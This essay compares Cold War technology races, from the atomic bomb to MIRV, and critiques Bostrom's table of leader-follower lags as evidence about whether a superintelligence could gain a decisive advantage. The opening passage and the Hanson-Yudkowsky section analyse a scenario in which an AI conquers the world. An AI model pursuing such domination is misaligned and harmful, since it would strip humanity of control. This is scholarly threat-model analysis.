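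People also don't always aim for the best result on average. They may settle for what is good enough, or refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, and the American dislike of striking first looks like an example. They are often unsure what would follow from an unprecedented and irreversible act, whereas a superintelligence might see the consequences more clearly. Conspirators have to worry that their own colleagues will betray or overthrow them, and an AI might not have that problem. Finally, Bostrom calls the harm from conquering the world by nuclear war almost unthinkable even during the monopoly, but he imagines a country so far ahead technologically that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone.

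These differences between a government and an AI are plausible, but most of them concern the willingness to act, while the Harmon Report is evidence about the ability. A bolder or more single-minded American government would have had the same 13 bombs in 1947. If it had also foreseen the consequences more clearly, it might have been less inclined to attack, since it would have expected the Red Army to reach Paris and the Soviet bomb programme to continue. Bostrom's point about cost bears most directly on the monopoly, and it depends on the leader having something much better than the bombs of the 1940s.

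### First tests and deployed forces

Another member of Grace's reading group argued that the United States could have attacked Soviet cities with the few bombs it had in the first year, then quickly replaced them while the Soviets were off balance. Such quick replacement is hard to believe, because the United States built only 7 weapons in 1946 and 4 in 1947. Someone else in the group replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, its army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, and that the loss of a few cities would probably have provoked it into taking the rest of Europe. The Harmon committee had reached a similar conclusion about the much larger attack planned for 1949.

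A better argument that the United States left an advantage unused is that it could have had far more bombs if it had wanted them. It built 43 weapons in 1948 and 123 in 1949. If the same expansion had begun two years earlier, the stockpile would have reached 170 in 1947 and 438 in 1949, just over the 400 that the armed forces wanted. It is doubtful that the country could have expanded production that early, because some of the growth came from more economical designs that it did not test until the spring of 1948. Even with more bombs, it would still have needed the bombers, the assembly teams and a list of Soviet atomic sites.

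The United States tested a nuclear weapon long before the Soviet Union did, but its nuclear force was very small for most of that lead. The usual figure of 49 months is the time between the two countries' first tests. The lag between deployed forces is the time the Soviet Union took to reach an arsenal size that the United States had already reached, and it varies with the size chosen. There are no official Soviet stockpile figures comparable to the American ones, but Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen published estimates in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

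| Year | United States (official) | Soviet Union (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 660 |
| 1959 | 12,298 | 1,060 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 2,471 |

The Soviet Union had 50 weapons in 1952, four years after the United States did, a lag no greater than the one between their first tests. It took between five and six years to match the American stockpile of 1949, six years to match that of 1955, and more than eleven to match that of 1959. By these estimates, it did not pass the United States until 1978, when the American stockpile was 24,418 warheads, according to the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). Warhead counts also do not show whether a country could deliver its weapons. The first Soviet atomic bomber, a copy of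 the B-29, could reach most of the United States only on a one-way flight. Bombers with the range to return came into service in the mid-1950s.

These longer lags are weaker evidence that a leader can win outright than they might seem. In 1955 the United States had twelve times as many weapons as the Soviet Union, and the gap in absolute numbers was still growing. But a follower does not have to match the leader's arsenal to be safe from it. It needs only enough weapons to do unacceptable damage in return, and those weapons must be likely to survive an attack.

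By the mid-1950s the United States could do much that it could not do in 1949. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which advised the Joint Chiefs, estimated that 25 weapons would leave the Soviets with virtually no capacity to make atomic bombs for a year. The same offensive would hit 645 airfields but leave some 320 emergency airfields untouched. At least 240 of those would be free of fallout, and Soviet bombers could use them to deliver the atomic bombs they already had.

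A leader in this position can dominate its rival only after its own deployed force becomes decisive and before the rival has a few usable weapons. If a decisive force required 400 bombs, the United States had one in 1951 at the earliest, when the Soviet Union already had about 25. The United States therefore probably never had a period in which it could have dominated the Soviet Union, despite its four-year monopoly.

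## Hydrogen bombs, satellites and missiles, 1952 to 1975

After the atomic bomb, Bostrom looked at five more races between the United States and the Soviet Union: the hydrogen bomb, the satellite, human spaceflight, the intercontinental missile, and MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. It is fairly obvious which two atomic bomb tests to compare, but most of the later races have several candidate milestones, and the choice among them can add years to the gap or change the winner.

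| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Leader and lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb test, counting the Soviet single-stage bomb | 1 November 1952 | 12 August 1953 | US, 9 months |
| Hydrogen bomb test, two-stage designs only | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 | US, 37 months |
| Hydrogen bomb dropped from an aircraft | May 1956 | 6 November 1955 | USSR, 6 months |
| Satellite in orbit | 31 January 1958 | 4 October 1957 | USSR, 4 months |
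| Person in space | 5 May 1961 | 12 April 1961 | USSR, 23 days |
| Person in orbit | 20 February 1962 | 12 April 1961 | USSR, 10 months |
| Intercontinental missile, full-range flight | 28 November 1958 | 21 August 1957 | USSR, 15 months |
| Intercontinental missile in service | September 1959 | January 1960 | US, 4 months |
| MIRV in service | 1970 | 1975 | US, 5 years |

### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets part of its energy from fusing light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones, and it needs an atomic bomb to start the reaction. Through most of the 1940s the physicist Edward Teller planned to heat one end of a cylinder of liquid hydrogen fuel and let the fusion spread through the rest. Calculations at Los Alamos in 1950 suggested that the fusion would die out, because the fuel would lose heat faster than the reaction could replace it.

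Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design for a hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb and a separate unit of fusion fuel sit inside one heavy case, and radiation from the bomb compresses the fuel before it burns. The United States tested the first of these two-stage devices, called Mike, in the Marshall Islands on 1 November 1952. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, put its force at more than 10 million tons of TNT. Mike was an experimental device that weighed some 80 tons with its refrigeration equipment, too heavy to use as a weapon.

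The Soviet bomb of August 1953 had only one stage. Its inventor, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, called it the Sloika, after a layered pastry, because it had alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, which ordinary explosives compressed. It yielded 400 kilotons, 20 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb, and an aircraft could carry it. But ordinary explosives can compress only a limited amount of material, and Soviet designers struggled to get a much bigger explosion from the same layout. In November 1955 they tested a two-stage bomb that fitted into the same casing as the Sloika. It yielded 1.6 megatons, even though they had deliberately halved its power.

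The Soviet lag was therefore about nine months if the Sloika was a hydrogen bomb and about 37 if it was not. Hans Bethe, who chaired the American panel that analysed its fallout, called it "a big boosted fission weapon". *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) puts the interval at three years and rejects the figure of about ten months, which was still often given. Wellerstein and Geist think American experts have been too dismissive. Fission supplied about 80 per cent of the Sloika's energy, but it supplied about the same share of Mike's. J. Carson Mark, an American weapons designer with no interest in the quarrel over names, said of the Sloika, "Want to call that a hydrogen bomb? Well, why not?" Wellerstein and Geist also point out that Americans had political reasons to play the Soviet bomb down or up, since a Soviet lead would have vindicated Teller and others who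 said that opponents of the hydrogen bomb had held the country back.

Even if Mark is right about the name, nine months is a poor measure of the lag, because the Soviet bomb had a single stage and the American one had two. The Americans had already fused a small amount of hydrogen fuel in the George test of May 1951. If any fusion counts, the gap is the 27 months between George and the Sloika, but that comparison is not very good either, because fusion contributed little to the George explosion. The 37-month gap is between two devices that worked in the same way. Bostrom also uses this figure, rounded to 36, although his table dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953.

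Goncharov, who worked on the Soviet two-stage bomb, prefers other milestones in *The Race Accelerates* (1996). He points out that the Soviet Union was the first country to drop a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft, in November 1955. The Soviet Union could also claim the first deliverable hydrogen bomb, since the Americans didn't test deliverable two-stage bombs until 1954. Goncharov concludes that by 1955 the Soviet Union had drawn level and was ahead in some respects. This is doubtful as a claim about military power, because the Americans had tested an ordinary fission bomb of several hundred kilotons in 1952 and could destroy a city without a Sloika.

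### Where the Soviets got the idea

The Soviet Union started work before the Mike test. On 31 January 1950 President Truman ordered the American programme to continue, and within four days a Soviet committee was discussing how to respond. On 26 February the Soviet government commissioned both the Sloika and a version of Teller's cylinder, which the Soviets called the Tube. It planned to test a model of the Sloika in June 1952, five months before Mike exploded, but the work took more than a year longer than planned.

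The Soviets were behind mainly because they lacked the two-stage idea. Teller and Ulam's report on it is dated 9 March 1951, and the US Mike test followed not quite 20 months later. Goncharov dates the equivalent Soviet discovery to March and April 1954, and the Soviet test also followed about 20 months later. Nearly all of the 37-month gap between the tests therefore comes from the three years between the two discoveries.

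Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who had spied at Los Alamos, may have given the Soviets an important part of the idea as early as 1948. His material included a scheme he had worked on with John von Neumann for using radiation to compress a small charge that would set off the main fuel. Soviet physicists thought this too complicated. By the end of 1950 they had chosen a simpler arrangement and kept his as a backup, which nobody analysed. Sakharov had suggested in January 1949 that a separate atomic bomb might compress the Sloika, but did not know how to make it do so evenly.

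After the Sloika test, the government told its physicists to develop a larger single-stage bomb, and Goncharov thinks this distracted them. Sakharov and his colleague Yakov Zel'dovich came close to the answer in a memo of 14 January 1954. They drew an atomic bomb and a fusion unit in one case and noted that more than half of the bomb's energy at first takes the form of radiation. But they ignored that stage of the explosion and instead calculated what hot gas would do.

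Over the next two or three months they, or someone near them, realized that radiation could provide the compression. Historians have proposed three main explanations: spies, fallout and the Soviets' own work.

Americans began arguing about how much spying had helped the Soviets even before the Mike test. Bethe wrote in May 1952 that everything important in the 1946 programme Fuchs knew had turned out to be wrong, and that it could only have led the Soviets into the same failure. Teller replied that the successful design was a fairly small change to ideas already in circulation in 1946, and that Fuchs had worked on some of them. The material Fuchs gave the Soviets in 1948 supports Teller about what they received, but Bethe seems right that it helped them little, since they put it aside for six years.

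In *The H-Bomb*, Hirsch and Mathews (1990) argue that the Americans may have given the secret away themselves by testing Mike in the open air. Fallout from a two-stage bomb contains unusual heavy atoms, from which skilled scientists can infer that something compressed the fuel far more than ordinary explosives could. Vannevar Bush had urged the government to postpone Mike partly because he expected the test to help the Soviets. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that he would expect the Soviets to need about three years to study the fallout and build a bomb. Britain seems to have learned the idea this way. Bethe said British scientists told him in 1960 that they had found it in debris that the Americans had collected from the 1955 Soviet test and given to them. Hirsch and Mathews admit that they do not know whether the Soviets used Mike's fallout in the same way.

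A Soviet report makes it look unlikely that Soviet scientists learned of the two-stage design from fallout. In February 1955 Kurchatov's laboratory described what it called the first systematic Soviet study of fallout from the American tests. Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955), in *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, wrote that Soviet scientists had sampled Mike's debris only in March 1953, four months after the explosion. The sample had about a hundredth of the radioactivity that they later thought they needed for a full analysis. Their study of the 1954 tests was much larger, with aircraft covering 390,000 kilometres over the Soviet Union and China. But the flights over the Soviet Union detected no increase in radioactivity until after 20 March 1954, when the search for the two-stage design was already well under way. After analysing the samples,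 the laboratory concluded that three of the American bombs were similar to the Sloika, and did not recognise that they had two stages.

The January memo is also hard to reconcile with the fallout theory. If debris from Mike had revealed the secret in 1953, Sakharov and Zel'dovich would hardly have left radiation out of their calculations in 1954.

Goncharov thinks the decisive help came from the American Bravo test of 1 March 1954. In his account, the Soviets could infer from the size of the explosion that an effective design existed. They had just given up on the Tube, and they knew that a Sloika could not produce such a yield, so only a two-stage bomb was left. *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, a Scientific American article by a historian of science, objects that no document shows anyone in the Soviet programme reasoning this way. It argues that Sakharov found the answer independently, and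 that Zel'dovich then recognised it as the idea in Fuchs's old report, which Sakharov had not seen. Thomas Reed, a former American weapons designer, suspects that another spy supplied a hint in 1954. Lev Feoktistov, who worked under Zel'dovich, also thought the idea came too suddenly to be wholly Soviet, and that a few words from a spy might have been enough.

Nobody has found a document that shows such a hint. Wellerstein and Geist report that even after the Soviets had their own two-stage design, they were unsure whether American bombs used the same principle, which they would have known if an American source had just given them the secret. Wellerstein and Geist add that the Russian security services never claimed the credit, although they had a motive to, since it would have diminished Sakharov, who became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident. Independent discovery is the most likely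 explanation, possibly with help from Fuchs's report and from the knowledge that the Americans had succeeded. If so, secrecy about the design delayed the Soviets by three years at most, even though the Americans kept the secret well.

### The satellite

The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit on 4 October 1957. The United States followed with Explorer 1 late in the evening of 31 January 1958, just under four months later. SpaceNews dates the launch to 1 February, which is correct in Greenwich Mean Time.

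The United States had been planning a satellite for years. In September 1954 Wernher von Braun, a German rocket engineer working for the US Army, wrote a paper on how to launch a small satellite with parts from Army missiles. The next month the international committee for the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme due to begin in 1957, called for satellites. NASA's *Vanguard* recounts that the White House announced in July 1955 that the United States would launch one.

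A committee under Homer Stewart then had to choose a rocket. The Army offered Orbiter, which used its Redstone missile. The Naval Research Laboratory offered what became Vanguard, to be developed from the Viking research rocket. The Air Force also proposed launching a 150-pound satellite on its unfinished Atlas missile, but only if neither of the other plans was acceptable, according to NASA's *Selecting a Satellite Plan*. The committee voted on 3 August 1955. Popular Science's *The Interservice Rivalry that Delayed America's First Satellite Launch* reports three votes for Vanguard and two for Orbiter. Two other members, who knew little about missiles, sided with the majority. The one absent member preferred Orbiter. If he had attended and persuaded those two, the Army would have won.

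Von Braun's team kept building rockets to test missile parts. On 20 September 1956, more than a year before Sputnik, it had a Jupiter-C ready at Cape Canaveral that was almost identical to the rocket that later launched Explorer 1. Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space* says the Jupiter-C lacked only a working fourth stage. With one, it might have put a small satellite into orbit that day. It might also have failed, as new rockets often did, but the Army would have had a year to try again.

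After Sputnik the government still relied on Vanguard, which exploded on the launch pad on 6 December 1957 in front of a television audience. The Army had received permission in November to prepare its own launch, and needed about twelve weeks. If it had received permission on the day after Sputnik and worked at the same speed, it would have launched Explorer 1 around the end of December, less than three months after Sputnik. If it had received permission in 1955, the United States would probably have been first.

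After Sputnik, Time's *Why It Failed to Live Up to Its Name* quoted the director of a Philadelphia planetarium, who called the 1955 choice an "astonishing piece of stupidity", but the government had reasons for it. It wanted to keep the satellite separate from military missiles to avoid interfering with more urgent work. A civilian satellite might also help establish that countries could fly over one another in space, which would be useful once the United States had spy satellites. The government does not seem to have expected the public to care so much about who was first. The four-month gap is therefore a poor measure of how far behind American rocket engineers were.

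The gap between the first Soviet and American satellites is a better measure of urgency than of technical ability, because the Soviets changed their plans to be first. They had meant to launch a large scientific laboratory, but when it ran late they built a simple sphere with a radio transmitter instead. The Soviet Union was still well ahead in the weight its rockets could carry, and even the simplified Sputnik weighed 84 kilograms, six times as much as Explorer 1.

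### The first people in space

Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth once on 12 April 1961. Alan Shepard followed on 5 May with a flight of about 15 minutes that did not reach orbit. The 23-day gap between the flights is the shortest that Bostrom uses.

Gagarin had orbited the Earth, which requires a speed of nearly eight kilometres a second. Shepard's Redstone rocket could give his capsule less than a third of that speed. The first American to orbit was John Glenn, who circled the Earth three times on 20 February 1962, just over ten months after Gagarin's flight. Gherman Titov had already spent a day in orbit in August 1961. No American did that until May 1963, a lag of 21 months.

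The United States could easily have sent the first person into space. NASA had considered launching Shepard in March 1961, but in January a rocket carrying a chimpanzee called Ham had gone too high and too far, and von Braun wanted one more test without a person on board. That test went well on 24 March. If Shepard had been in the capsule, an American would have reached space nearly three weeks before anyone else, but the Soviet Union would still have put a person into orbit ten months before the United States did.

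The longer gap came from the rockets. Gagarin's spacecraft weighed nearly five tonnes, and the Soviet Union launched it on a modified version of its first intercontinental missile, the R-7. Glenn's weighed about 1.4 tonnes and needed an Atlas missile, which was not reliable enough until late 1961. The R-7 was so powerful because its designers had expected it to carry a very heavy bomb. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that the government set the missile's size by his weight estimate for the Sloika's planned successor, a single-stage bomb that the Soviets abandoned without testing.

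### The intercontinental missile

A Soviet R-7 missile flew its full range on 21 August 1957, from Kazakhstan to the Kamchatka peninsula, though its dummy warhead broke up on the way down. Atlas, the American equivalent, first flew its full range on 28 November 1958. By this measure, the Soviet Union led by 15 months.

Bostrom compares when each country had a missile in service, and by that measure the United States led by four months. The Air Force declared Atlas operational in September 1959, and the Soviet armed forces formally accepted the R-7 in January 1960. It is reasonable to compare either when each country could build such a missile or when it could use one in a war, although for some time neither country had more than a handful.

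The Soviets at first had more reason to hurry to build an intercontinental missile, because American bombers could reach the Soviet Union from bases in Europe and Asia, while the Soviet Union had no bases close to the United States. The Americans also chose to wait for lighter warheads. Before the hydrogen bomb tests, they had expected an intercontinental missile to need a huge rocket. In early 1954 an advisory committee under John von Neumann reported that much lighter bombs were coming, and that May the Air Force made its Atlas missile its top priority. The Soviet government approved the R-7 missile the same month and went ahead with a huge rocket.

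The R-7's size then became a problem because the missile needed an enormous launch site that was easy to see and attack, and crews took many hours to prepare and fuel it. Soviet leaders built very few R-7s and waited for a more practical missile, the R-16. The R-16's first attempted launch, in October 1960, ended in an explosion that killed dozens of people, including the commander of the Soviet missile forces.

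### The missile gap

Americans knew about the Soviet test flights but not about the decision to build so few missiles. In August 1958 the American intelligence agencies jointly judged, in a National Intelligence Estimate, that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in service in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The shortfall Americans expected became known as the missile gap, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in the 1960 presidential election.

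The missile gap was in the Americans' favour. The United States had begun to photograph the Soviet Union from satellites in August 1960, and by September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The usual count of R-7 launchers in service at the main base is four, which makes the 1958 forecast for 1961 more than a hundred times too high.

The analysts had estimated how many missiles Soviet industry could make if ordered to. They had little evidence that it was making that many, though it was not absurd to expect this of a country that had been first with both the missile and the satellite. The American spy planes that flew over the Soviet Union until May 1960 had found no large force, but they had not covered enough territory to rule one out. The CIA had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb to come later than it did, but less than ten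 years afterwards it took successful missile tests as a sign that a large force would soon follow.

The United States overreacted to the Soviet lead in missile tests. It expanded its missile programmes after Sputnik, and Kennedy expanded them again even though his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no gap. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, which had not turned its lead in testing into a large deployed force.

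### Several warheads on one missile

A MIRV missile carries a small manoeuvring stage that aims and releases its warheads one after another. The United States put its first, Minuteman III, into service in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in 1975. The gap is about the same if measured from flight tests, since the Americans began theirs in August 1968 and announced in August 1973 that they had detected Soviet tests.

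An earlier Soviet candidate was a large missile known in the West as the SS-9, which the Soviet Union began testing with three warheads in 1968. American officials argued for the next year or so about whether it could aim them at separate targets. If it could, there would have been almost no lag, but most analysts eventually concluded that the warheads fell in a pattern around a single target.

The Soviets needed lighter warheads, better guidance and compact computers for MIRV, all areas in which the Americans were ahead. American development was under way by the mid-1960s, while the Soviet government concentrated on catching up in the number of missiles until around 1969 and 1970, when it approved its first generation of MIRV missiles.

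By 1970 the Soviet Union had missile submarines and more than 1,300 intercontinental missiles, compared with 1,054 intercontinental missiles for the United States. MIRV, which let one missile carry several separately aimed warheads, allowed the Americans to add thousands of warheads over the next five years. But the warheads on Minuteman III were too small and not quite accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their concrete silos, and they could not hit submarines at sea. Even without MIRV, the Soviet Union could still have destroyed American cities after an American attack, so a five-year lead in MIRV did not come close to giving the Americans domination.

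MIRV helped the Soviets a great deal once they had it, because their missiles were bigger. Minuteman III carried three warheads, and the largest Soviet missile carried eight or ten. By the late 1970s many American strategists feared that a Soviet attack could destroy most of the Minuteman force in its silos. A 1972 arms control agreement had limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, partly because the Americans had not wanted to give up their lead. Henry Kissinger, who had been national security adviser when the United States deployed MIRV, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about what a world with MIRV would be like.

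### What the short gaps share

Where the gap was only a few weeks or months, both countries had been working towards the same goal for years. Both had studied captured German rockets since 1945 and made their main decisions on the intercontinental missile in the same month of 1954. The Americans announced plans for a satellite in July 1955, and the Soviet government approved one in January 1956. NASA started its programme to put a person into space in October 1958, seven months before the Soviet government formally approved its own. The projects were so close together that an extra test done as a precaution, or a committee vote, could decide which came first.

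In two of the longer gaps, most of the lag matches a late Soviet start. The Soviets began serious work on the atomic bomb about three years after the Americans, and on MIRV about five years after them. But both governments ordered work on the hydrogen bomb within a month of each other in 1950, and the Soviets still finished three years later because they lacked one idea. Years of parallel work let them use that idea quickly once they had it, but did not ensure that they would have it as soon as the Americans did.

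## Bostrom's table of technology races, 2014

How far a follower trails depends partly on how much of the leader's progress leaks, and people were debating this about AI six years before Bostrom published his table. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a debate that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held on a blog in late 2008. Hanson expected much of a leader's progress to leak. He wrote that early life seems to have wiped out every rival form of life on Earth, but that the first farmers and the first industrialists gained far less over everyone else, mainly because others could learn what they were doing. He also cited Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and email to the public in 1968 but lost most of its funding a few years later and never took over anything. Yudkowsky thought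 AI would be more like the arrival of human intelligence. In his post *Surprised by Brains*, two imaginary observers of the early Earth argue over whether chimpanzees, which share 95 per cent of their genome with humans, will have a part in what humans achieve. An AI's improvements to its own thinking might be just as hard to pass on, since nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. He imagined a state that had computer copies of human researchers, as well as advanced nanotechnology, one day before its rivals, and thought the copies might be running at a million times human speed within two hours. Hanson asked why other AIs would not soon pick up the first one's innovations. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, he still thought it "quite unlikely" that one AI team could go from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks.

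Bostrom, who thanks both men in his acknowledgements, took a position between them. He compared imitation to the headwind that slows the cyclist at the front of a race while the others ride in his shelter. But a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter, and a follower too far behind may not understand the leader's latest work or may lack the equipment it depends on. It is hard to tell by reasoning alone which effect is larger. The examples of chimpanzees and the first farmers don't help much either, because nobody can date their lags to within a century. So he collected some cases with better dates in a short feature labelled Box 5.

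### Silk, porcelain and the wheel

The box begins with older monopolies. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years. Anyone who revealed the technique, or took silkworms or their eggs abroad, faced the death penalty. The Romans paid high prices for silk and never learnt to make it. Around AD 300, a Japanese expedition reportedly carried off some eggs and four Chinese girls, and forced the girls to explain the craft. Byzantium began producing silk in 522.

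Bostrom is more cautious in his endnotes than in the box. He suspects the story of the four girls is too good to be true. The starting date is also uncertain, because some archaeologists think people in China may have used silk between 5000 and 3000 BC, while a genetic study suggests they domesticated the silkworm only about 4,100 years ago. If Japan learned the craft in AD 300, China's lead lasted between 2,400 and 5,300 years.

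Chinese potters were making porcelain by about AD 600, some eleven hundred years before Europeans mastered it in the eighteenth century. But Korean potters made it in the Middle Ages, and Japanese potters in the early 1600s, so the Chinese lead was centuries shorter if measured to the nearest follower, as in the Cold War races.

Wheeled vehicles appeared in Europe and Mesopotamia around 3500 BC but reached the Americas only after Columbus, about 5,000 years later. People in the Americas already had wheels, which they put on toys. Bostrom thinks they probably built no carts because they lacked good draught animals. If so, the 5,000-year gap is very weak evidence of how hard the wheel was to copy.

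Bostrom uses these cases to argue that technology now spreads faster than it used to. He relies on the Cold War to estimate the size of a modern lag.

### The six gaps

Bostrom's Table 7 lists the years in which ten countries reached each of six milestones, with a blank where a country never did. In the accompanying text, he estimates how many months the nearest follower trailed the leader in each race. The last column below comes from the years in his table.

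| Race | Leader | Nearest follower's lag | Third country's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States | 49 months | 7 years (Britain) |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States | 36 months | 5 years (Britain) |
| Satellite | Soviet Union | 4 months | 8 years (France) |
| Person in space | Soviet Union | 1 month | 42 years (China) |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 months | 9 years (Britain) |
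| MIRV | United States | 60 months | 9 years (Britain) |

Bostrom calls these figures very approximate, and they are the only numbers behind his conclusion that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. He mentions a large academic literature on patent races and arms races but does not review it. The table is a set of examples, so it would be unfair to judge it as a survey.

Still, later arguments depend on these numbers. The six lags have a mean of just under 26 months and a median of 20, but neither figure describes any actual race, because three of the lags are between 1 and 4 months and the other three are between 36 and 60. The median is halfway between the third and fourth lags in order of size, which are 4 and 36 months.

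Much of this pattern probably comes from one rocket, the Soviet R-7. The three short lags are for the satellite, the person in space and the intercontinental missile, and the Soviet Union used the R-7 or a version of it for all three. The Americans also adapted their missiles to launch satellites and astronauts. These look more like three results of one race in heavy rocketry than three separate races. Counting them as a single case with a lag of 4 months leaves four cases (4, 36, 49 and 60 months) and more than doubles the median, to 42.5 months.

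The lag also depended on which country was following. The Americans were 1 and 4 months behind when the Soviet Union led, while the Soviets were 4, 36, 49 and 60 months behind when the United States led. The United States was much richer and could put more money and people into a race once it cared about it. Because each lag depends partly on the follower's resources, it would have been different with another follower, even if the technology was just as hard to copy.

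### Other milestones, other medians

Bostrom acknowledges how much depends on the choice of milestone. The hydrogen bomb is the most awkward case because his figures don't match. The table dates the Soviet bomb to 1953, about a year after the American one, but the text gives a gap of 36 months, measured to the Soviet test of 1955. An endnote explains that the 1955 device was the first "true" fusion bomb because most of its energy came from fusion.

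This is not a good reason for choosing 1955, because the American device of 1952 got most of its energy from fission and so was not a true fusion bomb by the same standard. A better reason is that the American device and the 1955 Soviet one both had two stages. But 1953 is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know when each country first tested a bomb that got useful energy from fusion, and it would make the lag 9 months.

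Bostrom dates missiles with a range of more than 5,000 kilometres from when they entered service, but he dates bombs from their first tests and spacecraft from their first flights. Dating the missiles from their first full-range flight turns a 4-month American lead into a 15-month Soviet one. In human spaceflight, the lag grows from 1 month to 10 if the milestone is putting a person in orbit.

That makes three races with two defensible figures each. If the atomic bomb, the satellite and MIRV stay at 49, 4 and 60 months, the table can be filled in eight ways, with the following medians in months.

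| Milestones for spaceflight and the missile | Hydrogen bomb lag of 36 months | Hydrogen bomb lag of 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| First person in space, missile in service | 20 | 6.5 |
| First person in orbit, missile in service | 23 | 9.5 |
| First person in space, missile test | 25.5 | 12 |
| First person in orbit, missile test | 25.5 | 12.5 |

Bostrom's choices give the 20 in the top left corner. The opposite choice in all three races gives lags of 49, 9, 4, 10, 15 and 60 months and the 12.5 in the bottom right. The two clusters are then less distinct, since four of the six lags are between 4 and 15 months. The United States and the Soviet Union lead in three races each, whereas in Bostrom's version the United States leads in four and the Soviet Union in two.

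The choice of lag for the hydrogen bomb affects the median more than the other two choices together. With a lag of 36 months, the median is never below 20 months, and with a lag of 9 months it is never above 12.5. The typical Cold War lag can therefore roughly halve depending on how one classifies a single Soviet bomb, which is a little alarming.

A stricter approach would use the first successful test or flight in every race. MIRV flight tests also began about five years apart, so its lag stays at 60 months. The missile's lag becomes 15 months and spaceflight's stays at 1. The hydrogen bomb's could still be 9 or 36, depending on what counts as a hydrogen bomb, so the median is 12 or 25.5 months.

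The conclusion still holds after the changes because "a few months to a few years" is broad enough to cover every median in the table. That is good enough for an argument that needs only the rough size of a lag, but in a takeoff that lasts about a year, it matters a great deal whether the follower is six months or two years behind.

### How the number of competitors changes the gap

Bostrom doubts that lags between projects will ever disappear, even if surveillance and global communications make copying easier. Some projects will have better staff or leaders, and some will stumble on a better idea. A team that has chosen the wrong approach may need many months to switch to the right one, even if it can watch everything the leading project does. Soviet hydrogen bomb designers, for example, took about 20 months to get from the two-stage idea to a test.

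In an endnote, Bostrom argues that if projects' finishing times vary randomly and follow a normal distribution, the first two are likely to finish closer together when more projects compete. Hanson had listed the same effect in the 2008 debate and added that the winner's lead over the average competitor would grow. Bostrom adds that the gap between the first two "declines very slowly" as competitors join.

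He gives no figures, but they are easy to work out. Let the standard deviation be 12 months, so that about two-thirds of projects finish within a year of the average date. With two projects, the difference between their finishing times has a standard deviation of 12 × √2, or about 17 months. The average size of such a difference, whichever project wins, is √(2/π) times that, or about 0.8 times. So the expected gap is

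12 × √2 × √(2/π) = 24/√π ≈ 13.5 months.

For larger numbers of projects, statistical tables give the expected positions of the first and second in a random sample. Multiplying the difference by 12 gives the gap in months.

| Number of projects | Expected gap between first and second | Winner's expected lead over the average date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5 months | 7 months |
| 3 | 10 months | 10 months |
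| 5 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10 | 6.5 months | 18.5 months |

Both claims hold in this model. Going from five projects to ten cuts the expected gap by only about a fifth, and a hundred projects would still leave a gap of a little over four months. The winner's lead over the average project grows as the number of projects increases.

These are averages, and luck alone makes individual results vary widely. With two equally good projects and a standard deviation of 12 months, about one race in ten would end with a gap of two months or less, and one in ten with a gap of 28 months or more. A single narrow or wide gap is therefore weak evidence about how evenly matched the two sides were.

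The 12-month standard deviation is only an assumption. To produce an average gap of 26 months between two projects, as in Bostrom's six races, it would have to be about 23 months. With that much variation, the first two of ten projects would still finish an average of a year apart. But the 23-month estimate probably overstates the role of chance, because the model assumes that all projects start together with equal prospects, and the Soviets started late on the atomic bomb and MIRV. The model also assumes that finishing times are independent, but a leader's success often speeds up the follower by proving that the technology is possible.

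The bell curve is a bigger problem. It allows for an occasional project that finishes extraordinarily early, which is why the gap declines so slowly as projects are added. Suppose instead that no project can finish before a certain date, because some step takes a fixed time, and that after that date every unfinished project has the same chance of finishing in any given month. With the same standard deviation of 12 months, the expected gap is 12 months divided by the number of projects still running after the first one finishes. That gives 12 months for two projects, 6 for three, 3 for five and about 1.3 for ten.

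With ten projects, the expected lead is six and a half months under the bell curve, or about six weeks under the curve with an earliest possible date. The second curve seems more realistic for most large projects, which run years late far more often than they finish years early. The Soviet bomb had an earliest possible date because a reactor first had to produce the plutonium. A single clever idea, such as the two-stage hydrogen bomb, fits the bell curve better because someone might have it surprisingly early. Bostrom's "very slowly" may be right for races that depend on such an idea, but it is too strong as a general rule.

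Bostrom does not expect a large number of serious competitors. He notes that many people can design T-shirts, but in 2014 only a few firms in the world were developing the next generation of graphics cards, and two of them, AMD and Nvidia, had most of the market. A technology might attract more projects if it had many basic approaches to try, but many of those would probably be dead ends.

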